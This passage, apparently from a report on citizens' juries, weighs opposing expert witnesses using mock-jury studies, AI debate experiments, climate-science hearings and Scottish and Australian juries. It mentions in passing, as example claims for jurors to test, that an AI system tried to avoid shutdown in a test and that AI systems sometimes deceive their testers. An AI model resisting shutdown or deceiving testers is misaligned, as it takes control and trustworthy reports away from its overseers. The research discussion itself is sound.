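Getting a whole jury to agree was harder, and only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. The rest chose the other verdict or ran out of time. A jury was more likely to get it right if the members who favoured the accurate verdict talked about the experts' backgrounds as well as their research. The researchers had given the experts similar credentials, so these comments were a poor reason to prefer one expert. They still persuaded other jurors, so weak arguments evidently helped some juries reach the right verdict.

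Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) summarises a smaller experiment with 55 students. Half heard both experts cross-examined and half heard no cross-examination. Cross-examination lowered the students' opinion of the flawed expert but not of the sound one. Discussion moved students towards the sound expert. It helped those with low need for cognition most, especially when they had heard no cross-examination.

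This last result conflicts with the larger experiment, in which discussion seemed to make similar students do worse when they had heard only personal attacks. The attacks gave the students something irrelevant to discuss, which may explain the conflict. The safest conclusion for a citizens' jury is that an opponent should criticise the other expert's evidence. Questions about fees and affiliations can reveal a conflict of interest, but they don't help participants judge a study.

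Neither experiment compared two experts with one, so they can't show whether adding the second expert helped. The participants were also students who heard a simplified dispute. Each flaw was a textbook mistake that a lawyer could explain in a few sentences, and many expert disagreements about AI don't involve a mistake like that.

### When real jurors ask the questions

In the mock trials, lawyers asked all the questions. In *Juror Questions During Trial*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) studied what happens when jurors can ask some themselves. Arizona lets jurors in civil cases submit written questions for witnesses. The lawyers can object before the judge decides whether the witness should answer. The researchers had video of 50 trials and of the juries' private discussions, along with all 829 questions the jurors submitted, about 17 per trial.

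Almost half of the jurors' questions were attempts at what the researchers call cross-checking, or comparing one piece of testimony with another to decide whom or what to believe. Many others asked for clarification or missing information, and few tried to argue for one side. Jurors questioned experts about the substance of difficult evidence as well as about the experts' backgrounds.

One juror asked about the height of a man whom an expert had used as a stand-in for the plaintiff when reconstructing an accident. If the two men differed in height, the reconstruction might be wrong. The juror didn't need any training in accident reconstruction to find this assumption.

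In Arizona, jurors' questions added little time to trials, in line with an earlier New Jersey estimate of about 30 minutes per trial, and the answers did not dominate the juries' discussions. Critics of the practice had expected jurors to waste time or become advocates.

Diamond and colleagues also describe two earlier field experiments. In the first, researchers randomly chose which of 160 trials in 33 American states would let jurors ask questions, and jurors who could ask them considered themselves better informed. In the second, which covered 239 criminal trials in Colorado, jurors who could ask questions were more likely to say that they had enough information to decide correctly. Both findings rely on jurors' own reports, so they don't show whether the jurors were actually better informed or more likely to decide correctly.

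These studies support giving participants time to question witnesses, since the Arizona jurors used their questions to test evidence. They don't show that participants can replace an expert opponent. A juror can ask how tall the model was, but might not know that a study needed a control group. The Arizona jurors could also build on the work of lawyers on both sides, who had already exposed many of the conflicts in the evidence.

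### AI debaters and lay judges

Research on AI safety provides the most direct comparison of two opposing experts with a single expert. Developers expect to build AI systems that know more than the people who check their answers. One proposal for checking those answers is to have two systems argue for different answers while a person judges the debate. To test this, researchers choose questions with known answers, assign one debater to the wrong answer, and measure how often judges without the relevant knowledge choose correctly.

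An early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used both human and AI debaters, who could read a text that the judges could not see. The judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two human debaters, compared with 74% after hearing a single human adviser. Debate between AIs brought no benefit, as the judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one AI adviser. The judges rated the AI debaters much worse than the humans at engaging with an opponent's argument, and the AI advisers were also bad at defending wrong answers.

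Newer AI systems argue better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 American adults to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

Participants first said whether they thought a claim was true. They then either read a debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or talked to a single copy that argued for one answer, which was the right one about half of the time. Both formats had three rounds, and in both the participant could ask questions and the copies could cite reference sources. Each format produced 448 judgments.

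In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a more recent system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their 507 participants, who each took part in only one session, judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters knew more than the participants but, unlike those in the 2023 experiment, had no special access to the answer.

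| Experiment | Accuracy with two debaters | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% afterwards | 74% afterwards |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | 78% afterwards | 80% afterwards |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% before, 70.1% afterwards | 61.4% before, 60.0% afterwards |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% afterwards | 51.3% before, 48.8% afterwards |

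In the two newer experiments, people who heard a debate ended up about 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate than people who heard one adviser. The debate group's 16-point improvement in the 2026 experiment looks larger partly because the group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. It finished at only 57.6%. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and didn't have specialists verify them.

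Debate mainly protected people from bad advice. Among participants with mainstream views in the COVID-19 experiment, 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser ended with someone giving up a correct answer for a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical participants also improved after debates, but their advantage over those who had a single adviser was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

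The single adviser in these experiments was as likely to be wrong as right, so it is a poor stand-in for a neutral scientist. In the COVID-19 results, participants scored about 84% when the adviser defended the right answer and 37% when the adviser defended the wrong one. If participants had responded in the same way, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would have produced higher scores than the debate, and one who was right 90% of the time would have brought scores to about 79%.

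This matters when a large majority of experts in a field agree. If the majority of lake scientists are usually right about such treatments, residents who hear only a scientist from that majority may judge the treatment more accurately than residents who hear a balanced debate. But the organiser has to know that the majority is reliable, and residents would be badly misled whenever it was wrong. Experts on AI extinction risk have no record of similar forecasts from which anyone could estimate their reliability.

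Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals do. Groups of two to four participants discussed a debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it (not a statistically significant rise), and 62.2% after the discussion. When the researchers instead combined people's separate answers in a vote that gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

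The mock jurors who had heard about a study's flaws seemed to learn more from discussion, but they had half an hour and a more detailed case. Organisers could allow for both results by asking participants for a private judgment before the discussion and comparing it with their judgment at the end. If the group's judgment shifts, the organisers can ask which argument changed people's minds.

### Forecasts with no answer to check

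All of these accuracy figures depend on the researchers knowing the right answer. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate moral and contentious questions, drawn from a pool that included whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They could measure which debater was more persuasive, but not whether the judge had become more accurate.

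The judge in that experiment was another AI system, so its reactions may differ from those of citizens. When the debaters took turns, it favoured whichever spoke second. Speaking second is an advantage because the second speaker can attack an argument that the first has no chance to defend. An organiser can reduce this advantage by collecting both experts' answers before either sees the other's, or by changing the order between rounds.

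The debates with known answers probably helped because the debaters knew something the participants did not. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for a similar condition, that when debaters have no private information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. AI researchers know more than most citizens about how current systems work, but part of the dispute is whether this makes them better at forecasting extinction.

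The task also differs, because people in these experiments chose between two answers, one of which was right. A citizen who hears one expert put the risk of extinction at 1% and another put it at 50% may reasonably settle on something in between, or decide that neither expert can justify a precise figure. Nobody today could check whether either conclusion was correct.

Opposing experts are likely to be more useful for testing the factual claims behind the forecast than for judging the forecast itself. If one witness tells a jury that an AI system tried to avoid shutdown in a test, an opponent can ask what instructions the system had and how often it happened. Those questions can be answered from records, and jurors can follow the exchange. The experts may still disagree about what the behaviour implies for much more capable systems, and the debate experiments give little reason to expect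 that the better debater will be right.

The experiments also do not show whether debate creates false balance. The researchers always set one debater against another and asked participants which answer was right, but not how many experts supported each side. A participant could therefore have chosen the right answer and still believed that the experts were evenly divided.

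## Two-sided hearings on climate science

Climate science is a useful field for studying false balance because researchers have repeatedly measured how many of its experts agree. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024), a guide to communicating scientific agreement, repeats the familiar figure that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Newer counts are slightly higher. In a survey published in 2021 by Krista Myers and colleagues, 98.7% of 153 climate experts said that the planet is warming mostly because of human activity.

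The public thinks climate scientists are much more divided than they are. According to the *Consensus Handbook*, people guess on average that 67% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and only 13% of Americans know that the figure is above 90%. Many science teachers don't know it either, and they present contrarian views alongside the mainstream ones.

Since 2014, American institutions have tried three times to have dissenting scientists formally challenge the consensus. The physicist Steven Koonin was involved in all three. He had been chief scientist at the oil company BP and an undersecretary of energy under President Obama.

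### Three against three in Brooklyn

The American Physical Society, which represents more than 50,000 physicists, reviews its public statements at least every five years. The word "incontrovertible" in its 2007 statement on climate change had annoyed some members, as Scientific American's *Physicists Battle over the Meaning of "Incontrovertible" in Global Warming Fight* recounts. Koonin chaired the group that reviewed the statement, and in January 2014 he invited six climate scientists to a one-day workshop in Brooklyn.

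William Collins, Isaac Held and Benjamin Santer held mainstream views. Collins was a lead author of the latest report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. John Christy, Judith Curry and Richard Lindzen were well-known critics of the mainstream views. A random draw of six scientists from a field split 97 to 3 would include three dissenters about once in 2,000 draws.

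The audience was mostly physicists, and Koonin said that none of his reviewers was a climate expert. The transcript, the American Physical Society's *Climate Change Statement Review Workshop* (2014), runs to more than 540 pages. The reviewers had sent the speakers questions in advance. Each speaker had 30 minutes, interrupted only by requests for clarification. The reviewers asked their questions next, and then the other experts could join in. Koonin kept the talks to physical science and warned the speakers that unsupported appeals to authority would not impress the society's members.

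He ended the day by reading out a series of increasingly contentious statements and asking the six for any objections. They quibbled over measurement errors but accepted that the planet had warmed. Nobody disputed that the extra carbon dioxide came mostly from fossil fuels, although Curry said she could not critically evaluate the question herself. Christy agreed that humans had influenced the climate but did not know how much. Lindzen thought that basic physics made some influence almost inevitable.

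The witnesses stopped agreeing when Koonin asked how much of the recent warming people had caused. The IPCC's answer was more than half of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Santer said he and a colleague had run simple climate models with many combinations of assumptions and had struggled to find any that put the human share well below half. Curry called this circular because, in her view, the analysis left out natural swings lasting several decades. Santer denied this. Curry thought the human share might be about half or lower, and Christy again said he didn't know.

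Lindzen was willing to attribute roughly half of the warming to humans, but he didn't think this settled much. The important number for policy is climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. He argued that even if people had caused all of the warming so far, the sensitivity could be as low as about 0.75 degrees, which he considered harmless.

Between them, the dissenters disagreed with the mainstream on at least two points, natural variation and sensitivity, and none of them denied that people affect the climate. A reader who knew only that the society had invited three scientists from each side would probably have imagined a much wider dispute. The series of statements did a lot to correct that impression, and an organiser could easily copy it.

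The workshop also showed that a non-specialist can mistake an old problem for a new one. Christy presented data in which climate models produced more warming high above the tropics than balloons and satellites had measured. Koonin said he had never heard of the mismatch and called its absence from the IPCC's documents a failure. Santer replied that he had published similar comparisons in 2005 and 2008, and Christy said that the IPCC had covered it, in a chapter that expressed low confidence in the measurements.

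Held accepted that the mismatch was a real problem. He added that when his team forced a model to warm less at that height, the model produced many more hurricanes, and that published research was evidence against such an increase. Because Santer and Held were also present, the reviewers learned within minutes that specialists knew about the mismatch, had studied it for years and had not explained it. A citizens' jury that heard only Christy might have concluded that climate scientists were hiding something.

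Koonin left the review later in 2014. In *APS Corrects Misstatements in ClimateWire Article* (2015), the society says that he wanted to express a more detailed view in public than a short statement allows. It denies that anyone forced him out or that its new draft was a step back from the 2007 position. The final version, the *15.3 Statement on Earth's Changing Climate* (2015), barely changed the society's position, although the dissenters had been able to make their case at length. It attributes an increasingly dominant share of the warming since the mid-twentieth century to human influence, calls the size of future effects uncertain, and repeats the 2007 call to cut emissions.

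### A red team that never met

During the workshop, Christy said he had spent 15 years asking Congress for a red team to examine climate models. A red team looks for flaws in a plan or analysis, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies use them to test their own assumptions. Santer answered that the Department of Energy had set up an independent group to evaluate the models more than 20 years earlier. He said that if the society wanted a red team, it should examine the satellite and balloon data as closely as the models, because far fewer groups were checking those data.

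Koonin took up the idea in *A ‘Red Team’ Exercise Would Strengthen Climate Science*, published in the Wall Street Journal in April 2017. He proposed that a red team write a critique of an official climate report and a blue team write a rebuttal. The two would keep exchanging documents until they had little left to add. A commission would then hold hearings to identify where the teams agreed and disagreed, and what might resolve the disagreements. This is close to the science court without its judges, since the teams would work mostly in writing and nobody would declare a winner.

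*Climate-consensus advocates ignore a whopper of a false-balance proposal* (Physics Today, 2017) treated the plan as false balance. In *Can a Red Team Exercise Exorcise the Climate Debate?*, Majkut (2017) argued that climate scientists were wrong to dismiss the plan and should see a properly run exercise as an opportunity.

Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Trump, liked the idea but wanted a debate, possibly on television, that would challenge scientists to prove that global warming is a serious threat, according to a Reuters report quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Steve Koonin's "Red Team/Blue Team" climate exercise is mentioned*. This version would have put the burden of proof on one side and dropped the slow exchange of documents, which was the most promising part of Koonin's plan.

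By November 2017 the EPA had drafted a press release announcing a red team review of the government's own climate assessment. NRDC, an environmental group that sued for the agency's emails, reports in *No Friend of Trump, Why Is Scott Pruitt Still at EPA?* that the draft left space for quotes from Koonin and another sceptic, William Happer. White House officials saw the draft and stopped it, according to E&E News' *White House called Pruitt's climate plans 'out of control'*. The president's chief of staff, John Kelly, considered the idea dead. FERN, a news organisation that covers food and the environment, reports that Kelly and other officials found it politically risky and badly thought out. Pruitt kept suggesting that it was still alive, but by June 2018 the scientist the agency had recruited to lead the review had given up.

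The teams never exchanged any written arguments, so nobody knows whether they would have narrowed the dispute. The episode fits Mazur's observation that the side losing a policy fight asks for the hearing. Christy had wanted a red team during the years when sceptics had little influence over policy. By 2017 the administration was already dismantling climate rules and may have seen little to gain from a public argument about the science.

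### Five authors and no opponents

The third attempt left out the other side. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five authors whom Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had chosen. Three of them, Christy, Curry and Koonin, had been at the Brooklyn meeting, where Santer and Held were there to answer them. The other two were the climatologist Roy Spencer and the economist Ross McKitrick. The five concluded that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that very aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good.

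On the day the review came out, the EPA cited the five authors' work to support its proposal to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

Mainstream scientists wrote the rebuttal on their own initiative. Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised more than 85 researchers, who published over 400 pages of criticism within about five weeks. They said the report used evidence selectively and misrepresented other people's work. In a separate review, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in September that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that later evidence had strengthened the case for it.

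Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued over how Wright set up the group, and he dissolved it in September. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be balanced and to meet in the open. The EPA still revoked the endangerment finding the following month. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate these emissions, and said it was not relying on the five authors' review.

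This resembles Koonin's plan in that a rebuttal followed a critique, but nobody was assigned to make each side answer the other or to list the claims both accepted. A citizen would have to compare hundreds of pages to find where the two sides disagreed. In 2014, Koonin had obtained a list of agreed claims from some of the same people in part of an afternoon.

### How much a head-count helps

An organiser who includes dissenters could tell the audience how few they are. This is a weight-of-evidence statement, meaning one that indicates which side most of the evidence or most experts support. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether an exact count is enough to prevent false balance.

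Koehler began by asking online participants to estimate the overall score, out of 100, that each of ten unnamed films had received on a review website. Participants saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and were divided about the other five. Some participants also read a line from each film's most positive review and a line from its most negative one, and Koehler told them how he had picked the lines.

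Participants who read these opposing lines distinguished less sharply between the praised films and the divisive ones. Koehler ran the experiment three times, with about 200 to 300 people each time, and the effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The largest effect came when participants had to rate each line before they scored the film, which forced them to pay attention to the lines. Jurors who listen to a witness for 20 minutes would also find it hard to ignore the dissenting view, so they may respond more like that group.

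The opposing lines lowered the praised films' scores by only 1.6 to 4.9 points, and participants still placed the two kinds of film at least 30 points apart. Their general impression of the critics changed more. In the third run, people who saw only the counts rated the critics' agreement with each other at 3.63 on average, while those who also read the opposing lines rated it at 2.53.

Koehler then used real votes by a panel of leading economists. Each of 402 participants saw one statement and the percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, while the panel split 38% to 36% on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

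He asked how much the panel agreed, how likely two of its members were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. Participants could have calculated the chance of a shared opinion from the percentages. For the carbon tax, with 93% in agreement, 5% uncertain and 2% opposed, that chance is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%.

The paired comments made participants see less agreement on the lopsided statements but hardly changed their view of the divided ones. This difference accounted for a small but statistically significant share of the variation in answers to the three questions combined, about 3%. It was not significant for the question about 20 further economists alone. Participants who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the lopsided statements to guide government policy. It made no difference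 whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

Everyone in these experiments saw the numbers, so the results show how much distortion remained, not how much the numbers removed. Koehler cites earlier research in which weight-of-evidence statements reduced the effect of false balance, sometimes without eliminating it. In one experiment on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, the numbers worked better next to a photograph of scientists who represented the majority. Koehler expects a video of two experts debating to distort people's impressions more than the written comments he used, but he didn't test this. None of his topics came from natural science.

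Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Participants who read contrarian views thought that experts agreed less, even when they also read the consensus view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference, so an organiser can't prevent the problem by inviting a dissenter with weaker credentials. Giving participants a weight-of-evidence statement afterwards helped. Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works, reports that emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight participants gave to people who deny climate change.

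A 2024 study of the head-count alone had a similar result. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested the 97% message in an experiment with more than 10,000 participants in 27 countries. The message substantially improved people's estimates of scientific agreement but only slightly changed their beliefs about the climate. This is probably reassuring for organisers who worry that a head-count would determine jurors' opinions.

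These results favour telling jurors how many experts support each side, and repeating the numbers after the dissenter has spoken. Doing so should reduce false balance a lot, but some will probably remain when nearly all experts are on one side. Organisers can check for it by asking jurors to estimate the numbers after the hearing.

### Whether open challenge earns trust

People can defend adversarial hearings without showing that the dissenters are right, because a consensus can be wrong and specialists who share an assumption may stop testing it. Koonin also expected open debate to improve public understanding, and Lindzen told the physicists in 2014 that they would do the public a service by showing how many questions remained.

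The Brooklyn workshop gives this defence some support. Held took seriously two findings that he said might change the consensus: the mismatch above the tropics and an apparent slowdown in warming since 1998. But neither was first discovered at the hearing, and the slowdown ended soon afterwards, with new temperature records in 2015 and 2016. Scientists who had been confident in long-term warming were right about that, though one success can't show that the majority will always be right.

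Curry provides the best evidence on trust. She had harshly criticised other professional societies for their climate statements, but in a summary that she repeats in Curry (2015), she gave the physicists "an A+" for their process. She praised its thoroughness and transparency, and the fact that the people writing the statement had no stake in the dispute. This is one participant's opinion, and nobody measured whether the public trusted the society more, but it suggests that dissenters can respect a process without getting the result they want.

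The 2025 review lacked the features she had praised. A politician with a known position chose the authors, they worked in private, and two of them, Christy and Curry, had argued the dissenting side in 2014. A defence based on openness can't justify that review, though it can justify an exercise like the 2014 workshop, provided the audience also learns how unusual the dissenters' views are among climate scientists.

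### From measured warming to a forecast about AI

The main dispute in 2014 was about what caused warming that had already happened. Both sides could cite thermometer, satellite and ocean measurements, and a few more years of data showed that the slowdown was temporary. Witnesses who disagree about AI extinction have evidence on how current systems behave, but they have no past extinction by AI to study, and they would learn that a forecast was too low only when it was too late. A juror therefore has better reason to defer to a large majority of climate scientists than to an equally large majority of AI researchers.

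There is also no AI equivalent of the 97% figure. Researchers split almost evenly on whether the risk is at least 10%, so Koehler's results suggest that hearing one witness on each side would do little to distort jurors' view of expert opinion on that question. Only a minority believe catastrophe is more likely than not, and the same two witnesses would make that belief look more common than it is. False balance on climate has the opposite effect, making the danger look more doubtful than most experts think it is.

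Koonin's method of reading out a series of claims would also work well for AI extinction risk, because it shows jurors where the witnesses start to disagree. An organiser could first ask whether AI systems sometimes deceive the people testing them, then whether developers will be able to control much more capable systems, and finally about extinction. The jurors would need a separate count of the experts who accept each claim, where surveys provide one.

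In Brooklyn, when his colleagues called for better observation networks, Lindzen also asked them to imagine that the network had already run for five or ten years and to say how its data would change their assessment. A juror could ask a witness on AI risk the same question about the next five years of test results. If neither witness can name a result that would change their estimate, more testing is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

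## Citizens' juries on wind farms and nuclear waste

The physicists who questioned climate scientists in Brooklyn could follow most of the technical argument. Members of a citizens' jury do a similar job but usually start with much less knowledge. Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in 1971 and later founded the Jefferson Center in Minneapolis to run juries and refine the method.

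In his design, witnesses with opposing views appear as they would at a trial, but the jurors do much of the questioning that lawyers would do in court.

People drawn by lot hold a range of views, but Bernard Manin, a French political theorist, argued in 2005 that they often wouldn't raise the objections themselves. His argument gives organisers a reason to call opposing witnesses.

### Why jurors may not raise the objections

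*Deliberación* (Manin, 2014) is the Spanish translation of a paper Manin gave at Princeton in October 2005. It starts from psychologists' repeated finding, since the late 1960s, that people who lean slightly towards one view tend to lean further towards it after discussing it with each other. Manin gives two explanations. People want the group's approval, so they move towards what seems to be its norm. They also hear more arguments for the view most members already hold, and several new arguments on one side can reasonably change someone's mind.

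A mixed group can have the same problem. Manin imagines an assembly whose members come from different backgrounds but all fear a killer who is still at large. Someone proposes giving the police more powers. The members think of different reasons to agree, and these add up. Few of them look for drawbacks, because they already have a good reason to act and nobody wants to seem opposed to public safety.

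Even when someone raises an objection, the others may not take it seriously. Manin cites an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty each became more convinced of their view after reading the same material on whether it deters crime. A later experiment found that highlighting the evidence against people's views did more to counter this than telling them to be fair. Groups also tend to discuss facts that all their members already know, so a fact known to only one juror may never come up.

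Manin therefore wants organisers to supply speakers who oppose each other. The Catholic Church similarly required a devil's advocate to argue against making a person a saint. *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (Manin, 2017) gives an older example from Athens. When someone proposed replacing a law, the Athenians elected five citizens to defend the existing one before a board drawn by lot.

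The speakers also have to disagree about the same proposal. Suppose a government can afford either to train unemployed people or to create public jobs for them. If one speaker praises training and the other praises public jobs, the listeners hear only the advantages of each. An organiser could easily make this mistake with AI by pairing a witness who warns about extinction with one who warns about biased algorithms. Each could speak for 15 minutes without giving the jurors any reason to doubt the other, even though the two may look like opponents.

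Manin accepts that a debate for and against one proposal simplifies the issue. He considers this an advantage, because ordinary citizens can follow a choice between two positions more easily than one among several overlapping measures. He would hold a separate debate on each question and let speakers defend their own interests if they declare them.

### The case for discussion

Researchers who studied a 1994 British deliberative poll on crime found no systematic shift toward extremes after discussion. The participants had read a balanced briefing and questioned balanced panels of experts and politicians, so Manin could take the result as support for his view. But the participants had also talked in small moderated groups with randomly assigned members, and the researchers didn't separate the effects of these features.

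The main reply comes from psychology. In *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, Landemore and Mercier (2012) respond to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose warnings about group polarisation Manin also uses. They argue that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. People look for reasons that support what they already believe when they make an argument, but they have more reason to check whether someone else's argument is sound, because they have to decide whether to accept it.

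On this account, a bias that misleads a person thinking alone does less harm in a group whose members disagree. Each member looks for support for their own view, and the others look for its flaws. Discussion can then provide much of the scrutiny that Manin expects from the speakers.

Niesen (2025) reviews Manin's collected essays in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin* and points out that Manin's account doesn't require listeners to discuss the issue with each other, or to take part at all. Niesen is also surprised that a theorist of deliberation is so enthusiastic about audiences that loudly approve or reject what they hear. But Manin did not want to abolish discussion. In 2005 he called debates a stimulus and prelude to it, and in 2017 he suggested that a live audience could question the speakers.

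Landemore and Mercier's reply is strongest when the members of a group know different things. On a technical issue, members may all lack the same knowledge. The residents in the lake example could probably judge Lind's argument about soft water once they heard it, but someone who knows about lakes would have to make it first. This is a good reason to invite opposing experts and still leave plenty of time for discussion.

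### Wind farms in three Scottish towns

In the autumn and winter of 2013–14, researchers ran three citizens' juries in Scotland on onshore wind farms, with opposing witnesses much as Manin recommends. Roberts and Escobar (2015) studied them in *Involving communities in deliberation*. The juries met in Aberfeldy, which already had a wind farm nearby; Helensburgh, which had a proposal for one; and Coldstream, which had neither. Each jury had 15 to 18 members, 47 in all, and met on two Saturdays two or three weeks apart.

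Jurors in Scotland had to say which principles should guide decisions about wind farms. The project was designed to study public deliberation rather than to inform a decision, according to *Citizens’ juries on wind farm development in Scotland* by ClimateXChange, a centre that advises the Scottish Government on climate policy. A board of organisations with a range of opinions on wind farms helped to choose the witnesses (ClimateXChange, 2015).

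Each jury heard five witnesses on the first Saturday. In one session, a neutral witness explained the background, "rather as a teacher might", as the organisers' brief put it. In each of the other two sessions, a supporter of wind farms faced an opponent. The witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20 minutes.

The jurors sent their remaining questions through the organisers, and the witnesses replied by email before the second Saturday. The jurors also took home a handbook the organisers had prepared from published sources. No witnesses came on the second Saturday, when the jurors discussed the issue and wrote their principles. Two organisers acted as information officers and answered questions from the handbook and the witnesses' talks. They sometimes challenged the jurors when everyone agreed too easily, which is close to what Manin's devil's advocate would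 do. Challenging the jurors also gave the organisers considerable influence over the discussion.

Roberts and Lightbody report that the jurors were concerned about "facts" and "truth" when evidence was contested, and that anecdotes and emotional stories affected them strongly. But the researchers who watched the juries saw them use most of their questions to learn facts or clarify what a witness meant. The jurors also tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed, and they referred back to the testimony on the second Saturday. These observations come from the team that ran the project, so outsiders might have judged the jurors' reasoning less favourably.

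None of the jurors had practised judging evidence before the first witness spoke. The team later recommended holding an introductory session on how to judge evidence and giving jurors time to compare their reactions after each group of witnesses.

James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, argues that conflicting testimony can help because people feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that the experts disagree. This is welcome when experts are divided, but it could lead participants to give a small minority more weight than they otherwise would when nearly all experts agree.

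The jurors learned a great deal, and what they heard probably affected their opinions more than the later discussion did. Manin cites a 2000 Australian jury on an environmental issue, whose members changed their attitudes more while receiving information than during the formal discussion. Landemore and Mercier dispute the broader claim that private reflection changes minds more than talking to others. But if the Australian finding applies more widely, the choice of witnesses may influence a jury's conclusions more than anything else.

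Choosing two supporters and two opponents as witnesses was defensible for the question the jurors had to answer. An engineer has no special authority on how much an unspoiled hillside is worth, so the organisers had no distribution of expert opinion to match. But the same four witnesses also spoke on all the factual claims, so jurors would have heard two people from each camp even on claims that most specialists accepted.

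The jurors found the neutral witness's information helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted that he was neutral. The supporters and opponents spoke in pairs, while he had no opponent, and one complaint was that nobody could cross-examine him. This could matter because, in Lind, Thibaut and Walker's study with law students, a partisan paired with a neutral lawyer gained an advantage. A witness who is labelled neutral but leans to one side could give that side a similar advantage, and the label might make jurors less likely to notice.

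Organisers could let the advocates read the neutral witness's talk beforehand and list anything they consider wrong or misleading. The witness could then correct any mistakes both they and the advocates recognise, and tell the jurors about the remaining objections. This would take extra work, but less than finding an expert whom both sides consider impartial.

### Why few witnesses would return

At the end, 97% of the jurors said they would take part in another jury. Most of the witnesses said they probably wouldn't, even if they had enjoyed it. Researchers interviewed all seven witnesses about six months after the juries, and five of them again after the project had published its results.

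The unpaid witnesses gave up Saturdays, travelled across the country, prepared talks and wrote follow-up answers. The organisers covered their expenses, and five of the seven thought payment would be unnecessary or inappropriate. One said that payment would compromise a witness's position. Several hadn't expected such demanding, adversarial questions. Most left after their own session and never saw the jurors use what they had said.

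They also doubted that the exercise was worthwhile. Four of the seven questioned how much the jurors could learn, and only two thought future juries might influence political decisions. At least three saw their job as educating the public, but a short talk and 20 minutes of questions left little time for that.

All seven disliked the format of one speaker for and one against. Most found it too simple for an issue with more than two sides, and three said it didn't help people learn. Some would have preferred a longer conversation with the jurors. The format may still have helped the jurors, because what makes opposition unpleasant for a witness can also make it useful. But organisers depend on volunteers, and experts who dislike a format may refuse to take part.

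The witnesses had little trust in each other either. Each believed their own evidence was sound and accused opponents of inaccurate facts, unsupported claims or loyalty to an industry. People from industry thought academics could say what they liked because nobody held them accountable. Three witnesses wanted the organisers to check everyone's evidence beforehand. The organisers had asked for the slides in advance, but none of the witnesses sent them.

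The organisers had difficulty recruiting witnesses and approached 25 people to find seven. About two-thirds of the 25 said they had no time, and the organisers used a member of the project's own board as one of the witnesses because nobody else was available. Several women declined, and all seven witnesses were men. A jury on AI extinction risk would probably have a similar problem, since the best-known researchers are few and busy. Those who agree to appear may also hold stronger views than those who don't.

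Witnesses might think better of the process if they saw more of it. In the New Brunswick jury on electricity, the organisers let one witness watch the citizens' discussions. That witness was impressed and reported learning a lot from the jurors and the other witnesses, though this is only one case. Organisers usually keep witnesses out so that jurors can speak freely, but a video recording would be a reasonable compromise if the jurors agreed.

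### Nuclear waste in South Australia

Unlike the Scottish jurors, who had no say in who addressed them, jurors in South Australia in 2016 chose their witnesses. A royal commission had examined whether the state should expand its part in the nuclear industry, including the storage of waste, and the state government used two juries to consider the findings.

The first jury had 50 members and met for four days in June and July. It had to choose the issues that a statewide consultation should cover. The jurors selected witnesses from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to the commission, and 23 gave evidence. Eight appeared on the second day, in two groups of four. Each witness spoke for ten minutes, and the jurors then questioned the group for 45 minutes. Another 12 contributed to themed sessions on the third day, one by recorded statement, and three sent written evidence because they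 couldn't attend.

A second jury of 350, including the original 50, met for five and a half days in October and November to weigh the choices. This time the list had 200 names, 160 suggested by a group of stakeholders and 40 added by the jurors. The jury heard from 31 witnesses.

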